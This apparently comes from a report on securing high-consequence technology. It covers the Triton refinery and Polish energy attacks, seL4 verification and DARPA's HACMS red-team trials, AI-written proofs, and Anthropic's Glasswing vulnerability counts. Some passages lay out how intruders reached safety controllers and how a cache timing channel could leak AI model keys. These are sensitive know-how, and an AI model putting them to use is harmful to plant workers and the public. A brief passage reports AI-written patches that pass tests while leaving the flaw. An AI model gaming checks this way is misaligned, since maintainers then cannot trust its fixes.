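War on the Rocks, a national-security site, has published an argument that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any use. According to the article, the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a limited first strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation. The proposed remedy is to rely less on limited nuclear strikes, which is a change of military policy that no improvement to the lock could replace.

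### Software in newer weapons

Age gives older American warheads some protection from hackers. In a 2023 review by the congressional auditor GAO, reproduced in part in HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains the warheads, said that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk. More modern weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more, and the officials said each programme was still considering how to manage the cyber risks.

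The factories are a more immediate concern because they already depend on computers. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic risk-management practices in their ordinary computer systems, production equipment or weapons technology. The simplest of the six is deciding who is responsible for what. GAO made nine recommendations, including a risk strategy for nuclear weapons and closer monitoring of subcontractors. The NNSA agreed with them, whereas NASA rejected several of GAO's recommendations about spacecraft.

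Agreement didn't bring quick results. MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reports that in June 2023 GAO still described the work on production equipment and weapons as being in its "early stages". That assessment is more than three years old, so it is a poor guide to the factories' condition today. The timing matters more for the new warheads, because their designers are making decisions in the 2020s that crews may have to live with for decades. A subtle change to a part during manufacture could undermine "always" long before anybody noticed.

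This spending has also benefited other fields. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the nuclear programme produced a vast range of security technology, much of it from the weapons laboratories. That supports Ruhl's more modest claim that work on one technology can yield lessons for others. It is weak evidence for a shared project, because the spin-offs came from government spending on a single kind of weapon.

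### What a safety controller does

A plant's separate safety system has its own controllers, which shut the process down if conditions become unsafe. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a malware analysis from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, describes them as specialised hardware designed primarily to be reliable and to fail predictably. They often have several main processors, test themselves continually and check for faulty sensors.

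Some safety controllers run three processors side by side and follow the majority. Suppose each processor has a 1 per cent chance of missing a dangerous pressure and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If any one processor could stop the plant, the controller would miss a real danger once in a million times, but the chance of a needless shutdown would be almost 3 per cent. If all three had to agree, those two chances would be reversed. With a majority vote, the chance of each kind of error falls to about 0.03 per cent.

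Voting therefore makes a safety controller less likely both to fail when it's needed and to act when it shouldn't. A second lock on a warhead can't do both. But an intruder who loads the same malicious program into all three processors controls every vote.

### The Triton attack

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Triton attack of 2017 targeted safety controllers, which are meant to shut a plant down before it fails.

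The target was a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The most detailed account comes from a US indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of Russia's Ministry of Defence. The charges are allegations, as the Department of Justice stresses in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Much of the sequence of events below comes from Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

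In May 2017 the attackers got into the company's office network, though the indictment doesn't explain how. They moved from there to a historian, a server that collects data from the plant's equipment. They used the historian and stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation, a computer on which engineers write programs for controllers. The workstation was connected to the safety controllers, a Schneider Electric product called Triconex. The attackers installed a back door and studied how the workstation and the controllers communicated.

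The attackers still faced a physical obstacle, because each controller has a key switch and accepts a new program only when the key is in the "PROGRAM" position. But at least some of the controllers were running with the key already there. In June the attackers put an early version of Triton on a controller that protected the burners and the sulphur recovery unit. The safety system detected it within minutes and shut the refinery down.

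The shutdown didn't get rid of the attackers. Several weeks later they put an improved version of their malware on another controller, and within hours it had copied itself to more controllers. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. According to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, a summary of an E&E News investigation, engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The stoppage lasted several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*.

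The plant survived largely because Triton had bugs. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the bugs caused an anomaly, several controllers detected it, and the facility automatically went into a safe state. A later investigation uncovered the malware. A design meant to handle equipment faults had also handled a clumsy attack. Better programmers might have left no anomaly to detect, and ICS-CERT warned that it had no reason to think Triton's makers had left their mistakes unfixed.

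Triton would not have caused an explosion by itself, even if it had worked perfectly. A safety system doesn't run the process, so a plant that is working properly keeps running if the safety system fails. The attackers would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state, or wait for an ordinary fault to do so. The Department of Justice alleges that they designed the malware to let the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. With the burners and the sulphur unit unprotected, the possible results included explosions and a release of toxic gas.

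Some weeks after the second shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded. In 2018, according to the indictment, they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

The refinery had left the route from the office network open and the key switches in the PROGRAM position. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* states that the malware, Triton, needed the key in that position, and advises owners never to leave it there. This advice can be hard to follow because some plants have to reprogram their safety controllers fairly often, as ICS-CERT acknowledged in an earlier analysis. Turning the key back afterwards wouldn't have been enough, because once Triton was in a controller's memory, the attackers could use it with the key in any position. A sensible compromise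 is to show an alarm on the operators' screens for as long as the key is in PROGRAM.

The FBI also recommends isolating safety systems and using a one-way link for any program that needs their data. A data diode would suit the historian, which only has to receive readings. The engineering workstation has to send programs to the controllers, so it belongs on the isolated network.

Newer Triconex controllers have a more modern defence, which is to check a program's digital signature. ICS-CERT called this a stop-gap at best, because the signing credentials are on the same workstation that the attackers had taken over. NASA's ground systems have a similar weakness, because an intruder at the console gets a valid tag on every false command.

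### Poland, December 2025

The best-documented recent attack on industrial controls took place on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. Security software at the large plant blocked the attackers' data-destroying program. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the controllers that grid operators use to supervise the sites, often by logging in with default passwords. The farms lost contact with the operators but kept generating electricity.

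Many of these controllers came from Hitachi. Some had a feature that checks the signature on new firmware, but it was switched off on all the controllers that had it. Even if it had been on, it might not have helped, because a flaw in the feature could let an attacker bypass it.

A smaller heat and power plant, with 50,000 residents on its heating network, had a worse morning. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack backwards from the damage, which took more than three months. In forward order, it went like this:

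1. The attackers got into a wind farm through its firewall, which allowed remote logins from the internet with only a password.
2. They found a cellular router there, connected to a private mobile network that the local grid operator ran.
3. That network let any device contact any other. From 18 December the attackers searched it and found a controller at the heating plant with its default password.
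4. They used that controller as a bridge into the plant's own network, and explored for a week.
5. On 29 December they switched several Siemens controllers to "STOP" and set new passwords on them, so that the operators couldn't simply restart them.

As a precaution, the grid operator required wind farms to communicate with it over a simple serial link, which is hard to use for anything else. The wind farm complied, but the router also had an ordinary network connection for administration, which no rule covered.

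Customers continued to receive heat and electricity. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs, starting while the attackers were still in the network. Good backups and quick staff kept the outage short, though the resets erased logs that investigators wanted.

The plant at first blamed contractors doing maintenance at the time and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day. At the Saudi refinery, too, the attackers kept their access after the first shutdown. A shared team that collects reports of unexplained failures from many sites may spot attacks that each site would mistake for bad luck, and it doesn't need deep knowledge of turbines to do so.

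CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first known real attack through a private mobile network. CERT Polska believes many countries have similar configurations. Most of the remedies are familiar, such as changing default passwords, keeping devices from contacting each other without need, and treating the private network as no safer than the internet. Ordinary security practice would have worked well at the plant, which didn't have enough of it.

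Experts disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence. In 2021, US prosecutors charged three officers of the FSB unit over an earlier campaign. Members of the unit allegedly hid malware in genuine software updates for control systems and infected more than 17,000 devices, so installing updates promptly can sometimes let an attacker in.

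Attacks with physical effects remain fairly rare. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 such attacks in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024, although attacks by states and political activists doubled. Waterfall sells protection for such sites, but it publishes the full list of attacks it counted. Many incidents get little public explanation. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) describes an attack that stopped a small generator for four days in July. The government said little about it beyond denying any risk to the wider energy system.

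Ignorance of the machinery may be holding attackers back. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses ZionSiphon, malware for sabotaging Israeli water plants, whose developers finished the part that spreads by USB stick but not the part meant to open a valve. AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, the same family that attackers had stopped in Poland. An attacker would still need to know which valve to open in a particular plant, and when, but a patient intruder can study this from inside the network.

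### Working back from the worst outcome

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a four-phase method for plants that have to assume such an intruder will get in. In a simple example, two pumps feed a tank of pressurised gas, an outlet valve empties it, and the tank may burst if the pressure goes far above 10 bar.

The first phase is consequence prioritisation. Managers and engineers list the events that the organisation could not tolerate and score them by criteria such as harm to people, cost and recovery time. They assume that the attacker already has access and knows the plant, rather than estimating how likely a break-in is. Here, the event they choose is the tank bursting.

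The team then does a system-of-systems analysis, mapping everything relevant to that event. The map includes the pumps, the valve and their controllers, as well as the engineering workstation, the pump supplier's maintenance connection, the drawings on the file server, and the people who hold the keys.

In the third phase, consequence-based targeting, the team plans the attack. To burst the tank, an intruder would have to run both pumps, close the outlet and keep the safety controller from reacting. For each step, the team works out what access and knowledge the intruder would need. This can reveal unexpected things to protect, such as the drawings.

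In the last phase, mitigations and protections, engineers look for a way to make the planned attack fail. Better passwords and monitoring help, but engineers using CCE prefer a physical or engineered barrier that no software can override. For the tank, this is a mechanical relief valve, a disc that a spring holds shut against the gas. The force on the disc is the gas pressure multiplied by the disc's area, so at 10 bar the gas pushes on a disc of 20 square centimetres with 2,000 newtons, about the weight of 200 kilograms. If the engineers set the spring to that force, the valve opens at 10 bar whatever the controllers are doing, because no message on the network can change the spring.

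Most such tanks already have a relief valve, but the exercise is still needed because the valve also has to be big enough. Suppose each of two pumps can deliver 5 kilograms of gas per second and runs out of control on one day in a thousand. Both would do so on the same day by chance about once in 2,700 years, so a safety engineer might reasonably choose a valve that can release 5 kilograms per second. But an attacker can start both pumps at once. The third phase reveals that possibility, which means the plant needs a valve with twice the capacity.

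The valve has limits. If the gas is poisonous, the valve must discharge into equipment that treats it, and a computer may control that equipment. Someone on site can also close a pipe below the valve or neglect to maintain it. The intruder can still stop production, as in Poland, because the team set out to prevent a burst tank and accepted lesser losses.

A warhead's weak link works in much the same way, since no hacker can make a melted capacitor function. But while a simple part such as a spring or capacitor can respond directly to heat or pressure, it cannot distinguish the president's order from a good forgery, so a nuclear force still depends on codes and people for that.

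The safe position of a part can also depend on where it is installed. In the National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop on federal buildings, Joe Bush of the US Army Corps of Engineers gives the example of cooling valves that lose power. In Texas they stay fully open to keep the building cool, but in Fairbanks, Alaska, they close so that it doesn't get too cold. This rule has exceptions, because people and computers can heat a building enough that it needs cooling in winter.

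Bush also described the US military's attempt to apply a general risk framework, based on NIST's, to building controls. The framework called for 14-character passwords, but a thermostat takes a four-digit PIN. The construction staff couldn't turn the requirements into anything they could build. After specialists translated the framework, the designer of a low-risk system had about 150 items to deal with instead of 900. Other people may still have to meet many of the remaining 750, but the reduction suggests how much sorting a general catalogue needs before a building designer can use it.

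## The seL4 kernel: one proven component used in many machines

Specialists had to translate NIST's framework before anyone could use it to build a thermostat. Finished software might avoid much of that effort, because the same code can run in many kinds of machine. seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification requires, is the best test case for whether one investment can protect many dangerous technologies.

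### Keeping programs apart

The kernel is the part of an operating system that shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among its programs. It needs complete control of the machine to do this, so a flaw in it can give an attacker the same control. Conventional kernels such as Linux contain millions of lines of code, including the drivers that operate particular devices. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the few jobs that need complete control and leaves drivers, file storage and networking to ordinary programs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the verified kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, plus about 600 lines of assembly (hand-written machine instructions).

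Programs on seL4 can use only what the system's designer has explicitly allowed. Each permission, called a capability, covers one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and specifies what the program may do with it. The kernel keeps the capabilities in its own memory, where programs can't forge or edit them.

Suppose a drone has one program for its camera and another for flight control. The designer gives the camera program permission to read the camera and send pictures to the radio, but not to contact the motors. An attacker then takes over the camera program and tries to send the motors a message. The program can send it only through the kernel, by giving the number of a slot in its own table of capabilities. The kernel checks the slot, finds no permission for the message and returns an error, so the attacker can ruin the pictures but the drone keeps flying.

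### From the specification to the processor

The proof has several links, which the seL4 project describes on its website:

- A specification sets out exactly what each kernel operation should do, such as refusing a message when the slot is empty.
- The security proofs show that a kernel following this specification keeps programs apart. One program can't change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without permission.
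- The functional correctness proof shows that the C code does what the specification requires and nothing more.
- A final step covers the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. A compiler produces it from the C code and could introduce an error, so automatic tools check that the two match.

Not every processor and configuration has all of these links, but where they are complete, nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof also rules out whole classes of common mistakes, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The specification contains no such write, so code that does only what the specification requires can't make one.

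The original proof took about 20 person-years and ran to roughly 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The team therefore verified about 435 lines of C per person-year, or two per working day. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. The proof grew as the developers extended it, and by 2018 Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, counted more than 500,000 lines of proof for a kernel of about 10,000 lines.

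The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, such as the code that starts the machine. The project has an interest in reporting a good record, but the contrast is still informative because the same careful project produced both kinds of code for the same kernel.

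### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The best-known trial of seL4 was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017), from CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose staff worked on seL4, reports four hardware platforms, two of them aircraft: a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* gives the aircraft project's budget as US$18 million over four and a half years.

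How the engineers divided the work is relevant to Ruhl's proposal. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that every researcher could work on the quadcopter, but only Boeing's engineers had access to Little Bird. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's specialists then applied them to Little Bird. A shared project on several secret technologies could use the same arrangement, provided each technology's owner supplied specialists to apply the tools.

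The engineers changed much more than the kernel. According to DARPA (2025), they rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods. They also used programming languages that rule out common errors and generated parts of the system automatically from a verified design.

A "red team" of professional hackers tested the results, and at the start it could take over the aircraft remotely. Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016) reports that at the end of each 18-month phase, the engineers gave their quadcopter software to hackers from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website describes a test in which the red team had six weeks with Little Bird and more access to its computers than a real attacker could expect.

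The obvious way to attack the quadcopter was through the Wi-Fi connection to its camera, which the engineers had left unprotected. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the project, said hackers might still disrupt the camera but could not reach the flight controls or the part that authenticates and encrypts commands.

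The Little Bird helicopter had a USB port for storing flight data, and the red team wrote a virus to enter through it. The helicopter also had a camera that could lock on to a spot on the ground and send the aircraft into orbit above it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the virus and rogue camera software attacked the mission computer in flight, compromising some subsystems but not affecting the aircraft's safe operation. The two test pilots on board told DARPA that they couldn't tell the difference in how the protected version flew.

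Gernot Heiser (2021), who led much of the work on seL4, reported that DARPA later took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021 to let outsiders attack it, and that nobody there defeated its protection.

### Limits of the trial

The opinion article in Defense One (2025) calls the quadcopter's software "unbreakable", but a hacking contest can't establish that. Six weeks of attacks by a professional team is a serious test, but RAND's top class of attacker has 1,000 people and several years. The proof is stronger evidence of security against such an attacker, though it covers the kernel, not the whole helicopter.

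The trial also can't separate seL4's contribution from that of the other changes. Replacing four-fifths of the code would probably have removed many flaws even on an ordinary kernel. To measure seL4's contribution, DARPA would have needed a second aircraft with the rewritten software but without seL4, and nobody seems to have flown one.

Isolation offers limited protection against commands that arrive through a permitted channel. Little Bird's camera legitimately sends coordinates to the flight software, so the kernel has to deliver them whether they are true or false, and the flight software has to decide which to accept. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes the related criticism that HACMS didn't consider how seemingly harmless commands could make a drone fail. Running seL4 on a spacecraft also wouldn't stop an intruder at NASA's console without a login.

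### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually open about where faults could remain. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly are correct on Arm processors, with a similar amount on other processors. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which load the kernel and set up its starting state. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.

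These assumptions are much easier to check than the entire kernel, but many machines share them. An error in the boot code could affect every product that uses the same version, which is the usual common-mode risk of a shared component. The proof makes such a failure less likely but doesn't reduce the number of machines it would affect.

The seL4 proof relies on an assumption about direct memory access that is especially awkward for data centres. Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, which makes large transfers faster. A faulty or hijacked driver could tell such a device to overwrite the kernel, so the project says that the drivers for these devices "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to hold. A drone has few such devices, but the AI chips and network cards in a data centre rely heavily on direct memory access.

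The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing. Two programs on one processor may share a cache, which is a small, fast memory. A program that knows a secret can fill the cache to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0. The other program recovers the bit by measuring how long its own reads take, even though the kernel passes no message between them.

How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. If such a channel leaked 100 bits per second, copying a 2-terabyte AI model through it would take about 5,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only the key to read it.

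The system's designer can also make mistakes that the kernel then enforces. For example, giving the camera program permission to write to the flight controller's memory would defeat the isolation, even with a perfect kernel. seL4 has a language for describing which programs may access what and, on some configurations, a verified program that sets up the machine to match the description. But someone still has to decide which accesses are safe. SecureDNA had a similar gap between its proofs and the system around them.

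### Newer versions and DARPA's follow-on work

The list of proven features has grown this year. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by several of seL4's proof engineers, reported in August that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. In June, Proofcraft had finished the functional correctness proof of a version for machines, such as cars, that mix urgent and less urgent tasks. That proof applies to RISC-V, an open processor design, and the company is moving it to Arm under PROVERS, a newer DARPA programme.

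Some restrictions that made seL4 hard to use are also disappearing. To prevent information from leaking between groups of programs, developers previously had to fix each group's share of processor time for the system's entire life. The kernel now lets them load a different schedule for each phase, so a machine can start up with long time slots and then switch to short ones. Proofcraft, with German government funding, is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. The ordinary multicore version remains unverified, which is a serious limitation because almost every large computer has many cores.

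PROVERS has also worked on reducing how much software must be rewritten. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes running its existing software for groups of drones, unmodified, on seL4 inside a virtual machine, a sealed environment that behaves like a separate computer. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission on real hardware, while the kernel controlled everything that entered or left the virtual machine.

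This is much cheaper than what HACMS did to the quadcopter, but it also protects less. The old software keeps all its flaws, and an attacker who exploits one can still control everything inside the virtual machine, including the mission. The benefit is that the attacker is kept away from the flight controls. This may be worthwhile for many owners of old equipment, since they would otherwise change nothing.

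### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

AI models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program can check the result. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that it hardly matters if a model writes an invalid proof, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. He expected this to make formal verification much cheaper.

At first the measured results on seL4 were modest. An earlier study reported that GPT-4 could prove 27 per cent of 340 theorems from the project. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that a company can run on its own computers, and in February they reported that it proved 52 per cent of 660. The two sets of theorems differ, so the comparison is only approximate. The small model did about as well on 451 theorems from three other security projects, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to seL4.

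*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, published in March 2026, included a less encouraging example. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were each given a typical seL4 theorem to prove, and both failed after about a minute of reasoning because they misused one of the project's specialised proof commands. The test covered only one theorem, and newer models have since overtaken both. The more lasting limitation of these tests is that a human had already stated each theorem, and Zhang and colleagues also gave their model relevant definitions and earlier results. Choosing the right theorems and intermediate steps is a large part of a proof engineer's job.

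Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is 900 times the length of seL4's original proof.

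Length is a poor measure of a proof's value, however. Claude's proofs concern machine code, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also proved a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. It proved that, from 239 starting points and for every input under 64 megabytes, a program would finish normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing its own internal checks. The proof applies within a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

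A DNA screening program that approved every order could satisfy that property perfectly and never crash, but it would be useless. To rule out such a program, somebody has to define hazardous orders in writing and prove that the program refuses them. Claude has also done some proofs of this stronger kind. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. But most dangerous technologies don't have a written standard as precise as zlib's for everything their software should do.

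As proofs take less work to produce, writing the specification takes a larger share of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*. They work at a verification company, which has an obvious interest in selling that skill, but the examples support their argument. The blog kirancodes discusses a compression program with a proof that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem doesn't cover what the program does with a malicious file that an attacker wrote by hand, without using the compressor.

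AI has greatly reduced the labour of proving simple properties of ordinary code. There is much less evidence about how much work it takes to build a new kernel or control system with a proof as strong as seL4's. If AI sped up only the proofs, big projects would still take a lot of work, even if the saving were large. At seL4's original pace, a 200,000-line program would take about 460 person-years. If AI removed 90 per cent of that, 46 would remain.

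### Where engineers use verified components

Military aviation has gone furthest with seL4, mostly because governments paid for the proofs and the first trials. Cloud computing has adopted formal methods more broadly. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and runs the same software on vast numbers of them, uses mathematical reasoning to check parts of its infrastructure. It can spread the cost of one proof over all its customers, whereas the builder of a single spacecraft has to justify the whole cost for one machine.

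None of the satellite radios that Planta and colleagues tested properly separated data passing through from instructions that change the radio, so they would benefit from better isolation. But seL4 uses virtual-memory hardware to protect programs. Many small, cheap chips lack that hardware, so adopting seL4 could require a new chip as well as new software.

Industrial plants usually buy a safety controller as a finished product, so the manufacturer would have to switch to a verified kernel. That kernel would not have stopped the Triton attackers from using a workstation that had permission to load new programs. It could have confined their program once it was running, if the designers had separated the processes the program could reach from the rest of the controller.

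AI companies have money and a strong reason to protect their weights, but their data centres are hard to verify because they combine many processor cores, devices with direct memory access and large drivers that change often. RAND's design for sealed data centres avoids some of these difficulties by using verified protocols between separate compartments instead of trying to prove everything inside them. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a broader RAND study, published in June, of whether mathematical methods could "meaningfully" secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

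RAND is also funding a direct test of the cost. *High Voltage* describes a project by Galois, a software verification company, and Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code with the help of AI. The code performs the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys before exchanging encrypted traffic. It is already in wide use, so the team has to verify software that other people wrote without a proof in mind. Most high-consequence systems are closer to this situation than to that of seL4, whose designers planned for verification from the start.

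## Finding and fixing flaws in shared software with AI

When software has no proof like seL4's, developers usually make it safer by finding and fixing its flaws one at a time. AI models can now do much of the work of finding flaws, and in 2026 companies began using them for this on a very large scale.

Using AI to find and fix flaws in shared software is the closest thing to Ruhl's proposal that anyone has tried. When someone fixes a flaw in Linux, an online shop, a satellite ground station and an AI data centre can all use the same fix, even if the person who wrote it doesn't know they exist.

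### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to help companies find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them, and gave partners access to its Mythos model. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia joined and that Anthropic pledged $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. Tech Brew put the membership at about 50 technology and finance companies plus the Pentagon. Confidentiality agreements limited what partners could tell outsiders until Anthropic relaxed them in May. OpenAI has a similar effort called Project Daybreak.

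Anthropic also does its own scanning of open-source software, which is the only part of the project that outsiders can measure. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash of the details in a public ledger. As with SecureDNA's hazard list, nobody can recover the details from the hash. Anthropic publishes the details once the agreed period of secrecy ends, and anyone can then hash them to confirm that they match the earlier entry. This makes it hard to change a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the finding was important.

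### Where the work piles up

A model first finds a crash or a suspected flaw. A person then reproduces the problem and decides whether it is real and how serious it is. Someone reports it privately to the maintainers, who look after the software. They write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for most of these steps. These are the figures for 2 November:

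| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers by the reviewed route | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not known |

About five in six candidates have had no outside review. More than 4,000 of the confirmed flaws don't appear in the count of reviewed reports. Some of these are probably duplicates, but Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report.

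Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The share was about one in sixteen in May, when Openwall (2026), a security project, copied figures from the same dashboard showing 97 flaws patched out of 1,596 reported. Since then maintainers have patched 532 more, just over three a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is rough because some of the reports are false alarms and because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November.

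In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. The new service scans a project for free if its maintainers ask. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once, which shifts the work of checking those reports to the maintainers.

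Maintainers can't easily solve the problem by hiring. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who maintain the core of PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70 per cent of websites. One of them reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. According to *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026), AI tools brought an influx of reports, and the PHP Foundation used part of a grant to take on another developer for a short time.

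AI could also write the fixes, but the published results are discouraging. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and made no unintended changes. Both models had low success rates, often blocking only some of the exploits or adding a check that passed the tests but left the underlying error in place. Newer models have since surpassed both, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs. Still, a fix that only looks right is a serious problem if maintainers are too busy to examine it.

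### A dispute over the count

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks Glasswing has fallen far short of its publicity. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, 15 more than two months earlier. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Garrity counted another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's request for comment when the article appeared.

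The dashboard's figure of 629 patched flaws is almost three times as high. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that both figures come from Anthropic's data. The larger one is the better measure of repairs because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The smaller one counts only entries that the ledger labels "fixed".

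Neither figure includes what the partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic said in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These fixes may be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders can't check how many of the flaws were dangerous. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

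Garrity also points out that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. He takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for two of Anthropic's own findings that are the same bug, so the rise reflects how Anthropic sorts its findings more than it reflects other people fixing the flaws first.

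His doubts about accuracy are harder to dismiss. Outside firms reviewed only a sixth of the findings, and Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of those were real. That figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or won't fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of Anthropic's 34 reports weren't vulnerabilities; six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. According to Cornelißen, curl now accepts reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many. Attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

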